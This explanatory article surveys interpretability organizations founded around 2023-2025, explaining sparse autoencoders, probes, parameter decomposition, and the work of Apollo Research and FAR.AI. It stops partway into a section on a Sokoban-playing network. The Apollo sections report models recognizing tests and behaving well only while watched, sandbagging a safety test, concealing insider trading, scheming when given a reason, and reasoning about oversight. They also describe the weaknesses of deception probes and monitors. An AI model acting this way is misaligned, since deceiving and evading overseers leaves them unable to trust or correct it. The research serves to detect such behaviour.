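# Interpretability organizations and startups founded between 2023 and 2025

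## What interpretability is, and who did it before 2023

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current artificial intelligence (AI). A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a network's rules by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Developers can therefore run the network without knowing how it arrives at an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

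Until 2023, a few large AI companies and universities did most interpretability research. Over the next three years, new nonprofits and companies such as Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce took it up, and FAR.AI, a slightly older nonprofit, built an interpretability programme. These organizations took their vocabulary and most of their first methods from the earlier groups.

Much of this earlier work is called mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network performs. Chris Olah coined the term while at OpenAI, and a 2021 report from Anthropic compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. People have since used the term more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists four meanings, ranging from research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network to any interpretability research. One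 of the four is purely social and covers whatever a certain community of researchers produces.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often study, the list that passes from layer to layer has 512 numbers for each token. Within some parts of a layer, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron.

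A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that corresponds to a recognizable concept. Researchers usually picture it as a direction: the concept adds a fixed set of proportions to the list, multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. French text adds multiples of (1, 0), and legal text adds multiples of (0.6, 0.8). For a French contract, with French at strength 2 and law at strength 5, the activations are

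2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4).

The first neuron outputs 5, of which 2 comes from the French and 3 from the law, but you can't tell that from the 5 alone. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a real one, in a small language model at Anthropic, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

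Suppose a third feature, cookery, has the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so some of the three must overlap. An English contract with law at strength 5 gives the activations (3, 4). Measuring along the French direction then gives 3, although the text contains no French. This false signal is called interference. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, with interference as a result.

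A network can store more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because two are then rarely present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

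Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, went much further. It argued that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition, and estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. This is still disputed. When the new organizations started, however, superposition was the leading explanation of why networks were hard to read, and several of them set out to address it.

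### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

Overlapping features are hard to recover because infinitely many combinations of them can produce the same activations. The activations (5, 4), for example, equal 2 parts French and 5 parts law, but they also equal 7 parts French, 2 parts law and 4 parts cookery. If features are sparse, the first combination is the better guess because its total strength is 7, compared with 13 for the second.

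A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to make that guess. It rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which it has to learn as it goes. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a version with two steps:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the list of activations, and each row of the table M holds the direction of one feature. The first step estimates a strength for every feature; ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second step adds the directions back up, each multiplied by its strength, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training then minimizes

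‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the strengths, so that a larger α forces a leaner recipe. No one tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. People, or another language model, label the features afterwards by reading the passages that activate them most.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the labels by having one model, GPT-4, describe a feature and another predict from the description where the feature would be active. By this measure the features beat single neurons and several older decomposition methods by a clear margin in the early layers, but barely in the last. Even so, the scores were modest. Among the first five features in one dictionary, the best scored 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match, and the one GPT-4 described as legal terms and court case references scored 0.19. The reconstruction also lost information.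 When the researchers substituted it for the real activations at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect only whether a particular property is present. A linear probe trained on texts labelled "legal" and "not legal" learns one weight for each neuron. In the two-neuron example, the weights (0, 1.25) work well. The French contract (5, 4) scores 1.25 × 4 = 5, exactly the strength of the law feature, and French alone always scores 0. With the cut-off at 2.5, the probe correctly classifies the contract as legal. But a recipe with cookery at strength 4 has the activations (−3.2, 2.4) and scores 3, so the probe wrongly classifies it as legal too. Nobody would have noticed this error if the training texts included no recipes.

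Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had used probes since about 2016 and knew of other weaknesses in them. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from a trained model's activations, because the experiments lacked proper baselines. Even a good probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

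Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding to or altering its activations while it runs, which directly tests whether the model uses a feature. To remove the law feature from the French contract, a researcher subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2, 0), and the later layers process the text as if it were only French. Adding a multiple of the same direction strengthens the feature. Cunningham and colleagues subtracted a feature that detects apostrophes, and the main effect was that the model became less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected. Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a commercial model until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

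A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone has thought to label. The same is usually true of a steering direction. An SAE doesn't need labels, but it does need a great many activations, and someone then has to sort through the features in its dictionary, which may number in the thousands.

### Where the work was done up to 2022

Olah worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI. Between March 2020 and April 2021, a group of researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles on networks that classify images. They traced how neurons combine. For example, a neuron that detects cars responds when neurons in an earlier layer detect wheels. Several of the researchers then joined Anthropic, a company founded in 2021, and began studying language models.

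In November 2022, Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* listed five organizations in the field: Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Conjecture. The first three were large AI developers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on causal tests of explanations and ran MLAB, a training course for people who wanted to enter AI safety. Conjecture, a London startup, had a team working on superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge co-wrote a Conjecture report with Black and others, as well as an early report on sparse autoencoders that Cunningham and colleagues built on. All three then signed the founding announcement of Apollo Research. EleutherAI, an open research collective, also contributed to the field by training language models, including Pythia, and releasing them for free.

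People who called their work mechanistic interpretability did it mostly outside academia, as Conjecture's overview says, but university researchers had been publishing on the internals of language models since at least 2016. They launched a workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and in 2020 the main conference of computational linguistics gave it its own track. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community's work on language continued this earlier research in both aims and methods, often without citing it. The two communities differed in culture. Many newcomers came from outside the discipline, drawn by the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, which people outside universities could follow if they knew where to look. Some even opposed publication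 because they feared it would help AI developers build more capable systems.

### What made new organizations possible

Researchers need access to a model itself to read its activations. Customers who use a commercial chatbot over the internet see only its text, so for years only the companies that owned the best models could study them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gave outsiders models they could study. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia, and Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE that the company later trained on Meta's Llama-3-8B. Outsiders still cannot look inside the closed models of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable systems, and can only hope that findings from open models carry over.

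Computing costs were low at first. Cunningham and colleagues trained an autoencoder in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Anthropic soon worked at a much larger scale. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion sets of activations to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features, and the company later extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. A small organization could invent and test methods, but it needed a lot of money to map the largest systems.

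The two SAE papers came out in September and October 2023 and gave the field a method that outsiders could copy. They help explain the organizations founded in 2024 better than those founded in 2023. Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May, months before either paper, and already reported work on a new approach to superposition.

Founders also needed researchers. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, spent time as an independent researcher, writing guides and software for beginners. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced Nanda as about to join DeepMind. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for several months, had been running since 2021. Hoagy Cunningham came through it, and two co-authors on the SAE paper lived on grants from charitable funders. A founder in 2023 could therefore hire people who had done publishable research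 but had never worked at an AI company.

Founders also had to choose a legal form. A nonprofit has no owners to pay a surplus to, and it usually relies on grants and donations. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project that lacks charitable status. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter commits its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Startups sell shares to investors in successive funding rounds, called seed, Series A, Series B and so on.

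By January 2025 the new organizations had a visible place in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey led from Apollo Research, had co-authors from FAR.AI, Goodfire, Timaeus and Leap Laboratories, as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities. The table lists the organizations by year. FAR.AI was founded in 2022 but is included for the interpretability work it did between 2023 and 2025.

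| Organization | Founded or announced | Interpretability work |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 2022 | One programme within a broader AI safety nonprofit |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Superposition, later parameter decomposition (splitting a network's weights into simple parts) |
| Leap Laboratories | 2023 | Commercial interpretability tools |
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | Public website for browsing features |
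| Timaeus | 2023 | How structure forms inside a network during training |
| Guide Labs | 2023 | Models designed to be interpretable from the start |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Commercial research and tools for reading and steering models |
| Simplex | 2024 | Mathematical theory of what networks represent |
| Transluce | 2024 | Public tools for examining AI models |

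## Apollo Research: an interpretability team inside an evaluation organization

Apollo Research is an AI safety organization in London that tests whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, and Lee Sharkey, who led research and strategy, launched it on 29 May 2023 with a team of eight. In its first two years it also had an interpretability team, which developed new ways to break neural networks down into their parts.

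### Why an evaluation organization studied interpretability

The founders worried about models that pretend to share their developers' aims. In the founding announcement, Apollo Research described this kind of deception as a crucial part of many scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe. Evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most are behavioural, meaning that testers give the model a task and judge its output. A capable enough model could recognize such a test and behave well until it was over. The founders expected models to eventually fool every behavioural test, at which point auditors would also need access to the models' internals.

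They also thought that interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most capable models, so they split the agenda into two arms, which they meant to combine later in a single set of tests. The behavioural arm would break deception into simpler abilities, such as a model's knowledge that it is an AI being tested, and measure each separately. The interpretability arm would work on superposition and ways to check interpretability tools, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a network and seeing whether a tool could find it. Apollo Research wrote in a later hiring post that it wanted both because examining internals along with behaviour offers stronger assurance than examining behaviour alone.

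The founders hoped Apollo would become an outside auditor for the frontier labs. ARC Evals already tested models for a wide range of dangerous abilities, mostly by studying their behaviour. Apollo planned to concentrate on deception and to do basic interpretability research from the beginning. The founders also promised that if their best tools proved inadequate for auditing dangerous models, they would make this widely known.

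### The first grants

Apollo started with enough money to begin work, but estimated it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Rethink Priorities, a US charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor. In June 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs. The grant page, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023), describes research on whether models are safe, with a focus on interpretability and detecting deception. Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700 for general support.

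Apollo also applied publicly for funding on Manifund, a website where individual grantmakers decide how to spend a budget. Its application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, asked for about $600,000. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Tristan Hume, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, coordinated to give a total of $300,000, including $100,000 from Hubinger.

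Hubinger was enthusiastic about deception evaluations and interpretability, and especially about combining them. An ideal agenda for a new organization, Hubinger wrote, would be close to Apollo's. Hubinger had also mentored Hobbhahn in the MATS programme, which was both a reason for confidence and a declared conflict of interest. Hubinger worried that Apollo might hire too fast, and that a small organization might struggle to get access to the best models, in which case its staff could perhaps do more good inside a large lab. Hume was less worried about model access, and thought outsiders could make progress in these areas without much computing power. Hume also pointed out that a London office could hire people who would have trouble getting a US visa.

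Other commenters asked whether Apollo needed so much money. Apollo replied that it budgeted about $200,000 a year per person, including computing and overheads, and that its salaries were between a half and a tenth of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Apollo, a software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000 to £420,000, excluding shares. Apollo also said several funders had given less because each assumed others would fill the gap.

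### A difficult first project

The interpretability team began by trying to build a framework and method from scratch in about nine months. The method, the Local Interaction Basis, was designed to find directions in a network's activations that matter to later layers and interact with few other directions. In a report on its first year, Apollo Research (2024) described the empirical results as mostly negative. The team had moved to large models before it was sure the method worked on toy ones.

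For six months, Apollo's interpretability team shared none of its research because it feared that the results would help developers build more capable AI. This left it without outside feedback, which was a bigger drawback than it had expected. Meanwhile, Apollo as a whole grew from seven to fifteen full-time staff in about eight months.

### End-to-end sparse dictionary learning

The team had more success with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), part of a general approach often called sparse dictionary learning. Sharkey had worked on SAEs before Apollo and supervised the study by Cunningham and colleagues.

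An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce a layer's activations as closely as possible. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that this is the wrong goal. For example, if a layer's activations contain a strong signal for French text that later layers ignore, training still penalizes the SAE for reproducing that signal badly. The SAE then uses part of its dictionary to represent something that doesn't affect the model's output.

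Their alternative judges the SAE by what happens at the end of the network. The researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's version, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the model's predictions with the original ones. Training minimizes

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁,

where y is the original set of probabilities for the next token and ŷ is the set after the replacement. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The second term is the same sparsity penalty as before, with φ in place of α. The weights of the original model stay fixed.

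This creates a new risk that the altered activations could lead to the right prediction by a route through the later layers that the original model never uses. The team therefore tested another version, which also penalizes differences between the original and altered activations in every later layer. The table compares three SAEs from the middle of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model released in 2019. The last column gives the rise in the model's prediction error from its value of 3.139 before the replacement.

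| Training method | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For about the same loss of accuracy, the ordinary SAE needed more than twice as many active features as the end-to-end one. The ordinary SAE's features also pointed in more similar directions, a sign of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones. Purely end-to-end training left activations in the later layers much further from the originals, confirming the concern about alternative routes, and adding the extra penalty largely corrected this. Braun and colleagues found the features from that version at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long,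 but giving the ordinary SAEs more data or larger dictionaries did not make them perform as well.

### From activations to weights

Even a perfect dictionary of features would show only what a network represents at each layer, not how the weights compute it. By 2024 researchers had raised other objections to SAEs besides their reconstruction errors. SAEs with different dictionary sizes find different features, so it is unclear which set, if any, consists of the network's real units. SAEs also don't explain why related features lie in particular geometric arrangements.

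In January 2025, the team's paper *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first of a family of methods for decomposing a network's weights. APD splits the weights into parameter components, each of which should correspond to one mechanism, meaning one piece of the computation the network has learned.

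The example of three features in two neurons can illustrate this. Suppose the network receives the strengths of French, law and cookery as inputs and multiplies them by these weights:

| | French | Law | Cookery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The French contract, with French at 2 and law at 5, gives the activations (5, 4), as before. A natural decomposition has three components, each a copy of the table that keeps one column and sets the others to zero.

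This decomposition meets the three aims that the team set:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: each input needs as few components as possible. The contract needs the French and law components, and removing the cookery component changes nothing.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little machinery as possible. The law component only reads the strength of one input and writes it in one direction, (0.6, 0.8).

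All three criteria are necessary. Keeping the whole table as a single component would be faithful and would need only one component per input, but it would explain nothing. Treating every weight as its own component would be faithful and simple, but the contract would need three components instead of two. To justify combining the criteria, the team cited the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation of some data is the shortest.

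In a real network nobody knows the columns in advance, so APD has to learn the components. It starts with a fixed number of them, each as large as the whole network, and repeats these steps for many inputs:

1. Run the original network and estimate how much each component contributes to the output. An exact answer would require a separate run for every combination of removed components, so APD uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights. These estimates are the attributions in the method's name.
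2. Add up the components with the highest attributions and run the network again with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three penalties, one for each aim.

If θ stands for the original weights, P₁ to P_C for the components and κ for the sum of the selected ones, the first two penalties are

faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + … + P_C

minimality: D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ)),

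where f(x; θ) is the network's output for an input x and D is a measure of the difference between two outputs. The simplicity penalty applies to the selected components. It grows with the number of independent directions that a component reads and writes, and with the number of layers it occupies.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks. The first was the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which stores five features in two dimensions. APD found one component for each feature. The components' directions nearly matched the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means identical), but their magnitudes were about 11% too small. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, they were about 6% too small.

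The second network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron helped compute several of them. APD again found a component for each function. When the team removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed if the component for the current input remained, but the error rose sharply if it was removed. Some components also computed part of a second function. This happened more often in the third network, which divided the same work between two layers.

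These results show that the approach can work, at least where researchers know roughly what to expect, but APD was still far from usable on a language model. Each component was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. The method also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and users had to set in advance how many components an average input should need, a number nobody knows for a real model.

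### Stochastic and adversarial decomposition at Goodfire

Sharkey, Braun and Lucius Bushnaq continued this research at Goodfire. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) presented a successor, SPD, although the three had done most of the work at Apollo.

SPD reduces memory use by using much smaller pieces. It splits each table of weights separately into subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction, like the law component above, so it needs only two lists of numbers. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a full table has about 2.4 million weights, while a subcomponent has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Researchers can then group subcomponents that work together into larger components.

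SPD also replaces attributions with a more direct test, which asks whether the network can do without a subcomponent. Small helper networks predict the importance g of every subcomponent for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0 gets a random strength anywhere from nothing to full, and one with g = 0.4 never falls below 0.4. Training penalizes any change in the output, and it also penalizes high values of g. The importance therefore stays high only where weakening the subcomponent would do damage, and users no longer have to guess how many pieces an input needs.

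On the five-feature network, SPD found the right directions and got their sizes right to within 1%. It also succeeded on two toy networks where APD had failed. One had an extra layer that passes on its two inputs unchanged, and SPD used only two of the 20 available subcomponents to represent that layer. This supports the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, since extra subcomponents would stop the sum from matching the original weights.

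SPD also revealed a mistake in APD's results. In the network with 100 functions, APD had divided the output weights into about 100 components, one per function, whereas SPD treated them as a single block that the network uses for every input. The researchers now think APD was wrong because they had chosen a poor value for the number of active components. They had not been certain beforehand which answer was correct, so even toy networks don't always provide a clear standard to test against.

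Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the next version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in April 2026. It was the first version to handle a complete language model. A good decomposition has to withstand weakening its supposedly unimportant subcomponents in any combination. If one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a method could wrongly label both unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the output. There are far too many combinations to try them all, and random sampling can miss the worst ones. VPD's main change is to search for the most damaging combination it can find and train the decomposition to withstand it. It also penalizes subcomponents that are often active, because some had combined two unrelated functions.

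The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) for each token. Many had recognizable roles. For example, two subcomponents in one of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, together detected the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". As a proof of concept, the team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions.

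The decomposition captures less of the model under stricter tests. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this by comparing the decomposed model's text predictions with those of the original model at earlier points in its training. With all subcomponents at full strength, the decomposed model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training. The figure fell to 27% when the researchers randomly weakened subcomponents, and to 8% when they kept only those with an importance above 0.5. An earlier project that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE reached 10%, but this comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

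Resistance to deliberate damage was limited too. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions had collapsed. The researchers argue that complete resistance would not be desirable, but nobody knows how much resistance is enough.

They also compared VPD with transcoders, small networks that imitate a layer using a few active features at a time. When each method used its usual training goal, VPD reproduced the model's behaviour more accurately for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the methods used the same goals, although VPD performed better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training.

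The largest open question is whether VPD works on larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposed a model about a thousand times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model in Apollo's deception study. In September 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features*, a paper on a competing method, reported that on larger models VPD yields parts that people can't interpret and edits that work poorly.

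### Probes that detect deception

While part of the team worked on new interpretability methods, in another project it tested whether existing ones could detect deception. This was the closest Apollo came to combining its interpretability and evaluation work. Apollo published the results in February 2025 as *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*.

The researchers studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations, using a simple set of examples from earlier research. The probe gives each token a deception score, and the researchers classified each response by its average score. Most importantly, they tested whether the probe still worked in more realistic situations that were absent from its training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a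 2026 study that drew on this work, describes two of these situations, one in which the model conceals insider trading and another in which it sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a safety test.

The researchers compared the probe's scores on deceptive responses, honest responses, and ordinary answers to requests unrelated to deception. Scores on the ordinary answers were by far the lowest. Apollo Research took this as a sign that the probe may partly detect text about deception, and not only deception itself. This would explain why it sometimes gave a high score when the model honestly confessed to an earlier lie. In other errors, the scores of individual tokens looked sensible but their average was misleading. In at least one case, the probe flagged an honest response for no identifiable reason.

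The probes' strengths depended on their training examples. A probe trained on stories in which a character has a reason to lie separated honest from deceptive responses well, but it could not tell deceptive responses from ordinary ones. For another probe, the researchers recorded activations after adding a question asking whether the last response was deceptive and the answer "No". This probe separated deceptive from ordinary responses almost perfectly. A probe that used SAE features instead of raw activations did somewhat worse on every comparison, which was disappointing because the hope had been that cleaner features would make such tasks easier.

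The researchers also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked it whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, even though the team had spent more effort on improving the probes. In these tests, access to Llama's internals brought no clear advantage over reading the text. But the deception was often visible in the transcript, whereas the founders' argument for interpretability concerned models that leave no visible sign of deception. Apollo said it most wanted to see that harder case tested. Before publication, it had concluded that probes could serve as one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough alone.

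### The plan for an independent centre

By the end of 2024, Apollo wanted a larger role in the field. A major philanthropic donor, whom Apollo did not name, had asked it to design a programme to support mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey began a review to find out what such a programme should fund. This became *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues released in January 2025 and published in a journal that September. The review collected the objections to SAEs and other current methods, and the Apollo team used it as part of its case for parameter decomposition.

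Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) drew on the same concerns to call for an interpretability organization outside the frontier labs. Apollo argued that useful applications of interpretability had historically depended on better methods, and that current methods, including some its own staff had helped develop, had serious flaws. It also said most researchers were following directions similar to the labs', so if the labs had chosen badly, nearly everyone would be making the same mistake. The organization Apollo proposed would improve interpretability methods, look for their weaknesses and pursue less fashionable ideas. Apollo wanted to become that organization and was looking for a large funder to support it.

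Apollo had little money for such an expansion. It had enough funding for about nine months at a time, and tried never to fall below six. It was still looking for donors who would commit at least a million dollars every year. Its leaders spent so much time raising money that their research and management suffered, as they had already complained in the first-year report. They also wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries". During the first year, some people Apollo had hoped to hire or keep had taken industry jobs because it could not match the pay or make firm offers quickly enough.

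### After the interpretability team left

By 3 June 2025 Sharkey was working at Goodfire. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced Sharkey as an Apollo co-founder who had recently left. Braun and Bushnaq also worked at Goodfire, which therefore had three of APD's five creators. Goodfire, rather than Apollo, became the centre for work on the method.

Apollo meanwhile expanded its work on scheming, its term for an AI system secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In 2024 it had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and found that several frontier models could scheme when given a reason to in a test. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation and would build products to monitor AI agents, a market it expected to be large (Apollo Research, 2026).

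Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described work in three areas, monitoring, governance and research on scheming. The scheming research had moved from testing current models to what Apollo calls the science of scheming, the study of whether and how future training will produce models with harmful aims. Apollo said it made this change because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Its monitoring team develops Watcher, a product that follows AI coding agents as they work and can block actions such as leaking passwords.

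Apollo does not mention an interpretability team in either announcement or explain what happened to the plan for a centre. Funding probably played a part, since the plan depended on a large donor at a time when Apollo was struggling to raise funds and pay competitive salaries, while its evaluation work was already bringing in contracts from governments and AI companies. But Apollo does not make this connection in either announcement.

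The problem that first led Apollo to interpretability has since become more pressing. Apollo now reports that models can develop extensive reasoning about oversight during training and appear better behaved when they reason this way. It expects models' written reasoning to become less reliable as evidence. In September 2026, Hobbhahn testified before the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. The founders had promised to give this kind of warning if that happened.

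## FAR.AI: interpretability as one programme of a larger nonprofit

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in July 2022. Like Apollo, it studies the behaviour of AI models and their internals, but interpretability is one of several programmes. FAR.AI also tests the safeguards of commercial models, works with governments on AI risk, and organizes workshops for researchers from companies, universities and public bodies. Much of its early research was on robustness, a system's ability to withstand unusual or hostile inputs. In 2023, for example, it published a simple strategy that consistently beats superhuman Go programs.

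### How interpretability fits the mission

FAR.AI tests many research ideas on a small scale and expands the most promising ones. One of its 2023 interpretability projects, codebook features, changed the network to make it easier to interpret. At each layer, the researchers replaced the usual activations with a list of learned codes, each either on or off. Later projects left the network unchanged and looked inside it for plans, causes or lies.

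By 2026 FAR.AI was using interpretability mainly to detect deception. Its deception team explained why in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), arguing, like Apollo's founders, that evaluations can't be trusted unless testers can reliably detect deception. The team also hoped that white-box tools, which read a model's internals rather than only its text, could eventually help developers make models more honest. In *The Deception Problem*, a newsletter from early 2026, FAR.AI's chief executive reported on a workshop where researchers from frontier labs, governments and universities discussed what a solution would require.

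### A network that plans

FAR.AI's most detailed interpretability project concerned a much simpler system, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push every box on a grid onto a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead.

The network follows a 2019 design called DRC(3,3). It has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. It is also recurrent, so it carries some activations over from one move to the next, which gives it a memory. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, receiving rewards for solving puzzles but no model of what each move would do.

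Researchers already had good evidence that the network plans. When they showed it the opening position ten times before letting it move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. A 2024 FAR.AI study found that it often paused for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changed faster during those steps. Researchers had also trained probes to predict future moves from the activations, but they had not explained how the weights produce a plan.

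*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives much of the answer. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them, which they called path channels, directly represent future moves. For example, if a "box right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square.

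They checked their labels by editing the activations and measuring how often they could make the agent take a different move of their choice. The table gives the results for the groups they tested, from a set of 10,000 moves.

| Channel group | What a high activation marks | Channels | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A square from which a box will move in a given direction | 20 | 86.3% |
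| Agent movement | A square from which the agent will move in a given direction | 10 | 53.2% |
| Combined path | Planned movement in two or more directions | 29 | |
| Next action, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, pooled | The next move, at every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Entity | A target, box or agent | 8 | |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 | |

The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. Even so, editing them worked much better than using the earlier probe for agent movement, which succeeded 20.7% of the time. The probe for box movement succeeded 82.5% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the probes had also relied on channels that correlate with the plan but do not cause the moves.

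In another test, the researchers erased the information a channel carried over from earlier moves but let it respond to the current position. Doing this to the 59 path channels (the first three groups in the table) reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The difference wasn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing this information from 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

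Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold moves further ahead. This helps when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second box's move until the first box has passed, and then the matching short-term channel becomes active.

### How the network builds a plan

The network builds its plans with kernels, small tables of weights that update each square's activation from the previous activations of that square and its neighbours. The same kernel applies to every square on the board. Because the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could directly interpret the kernels that connect them.

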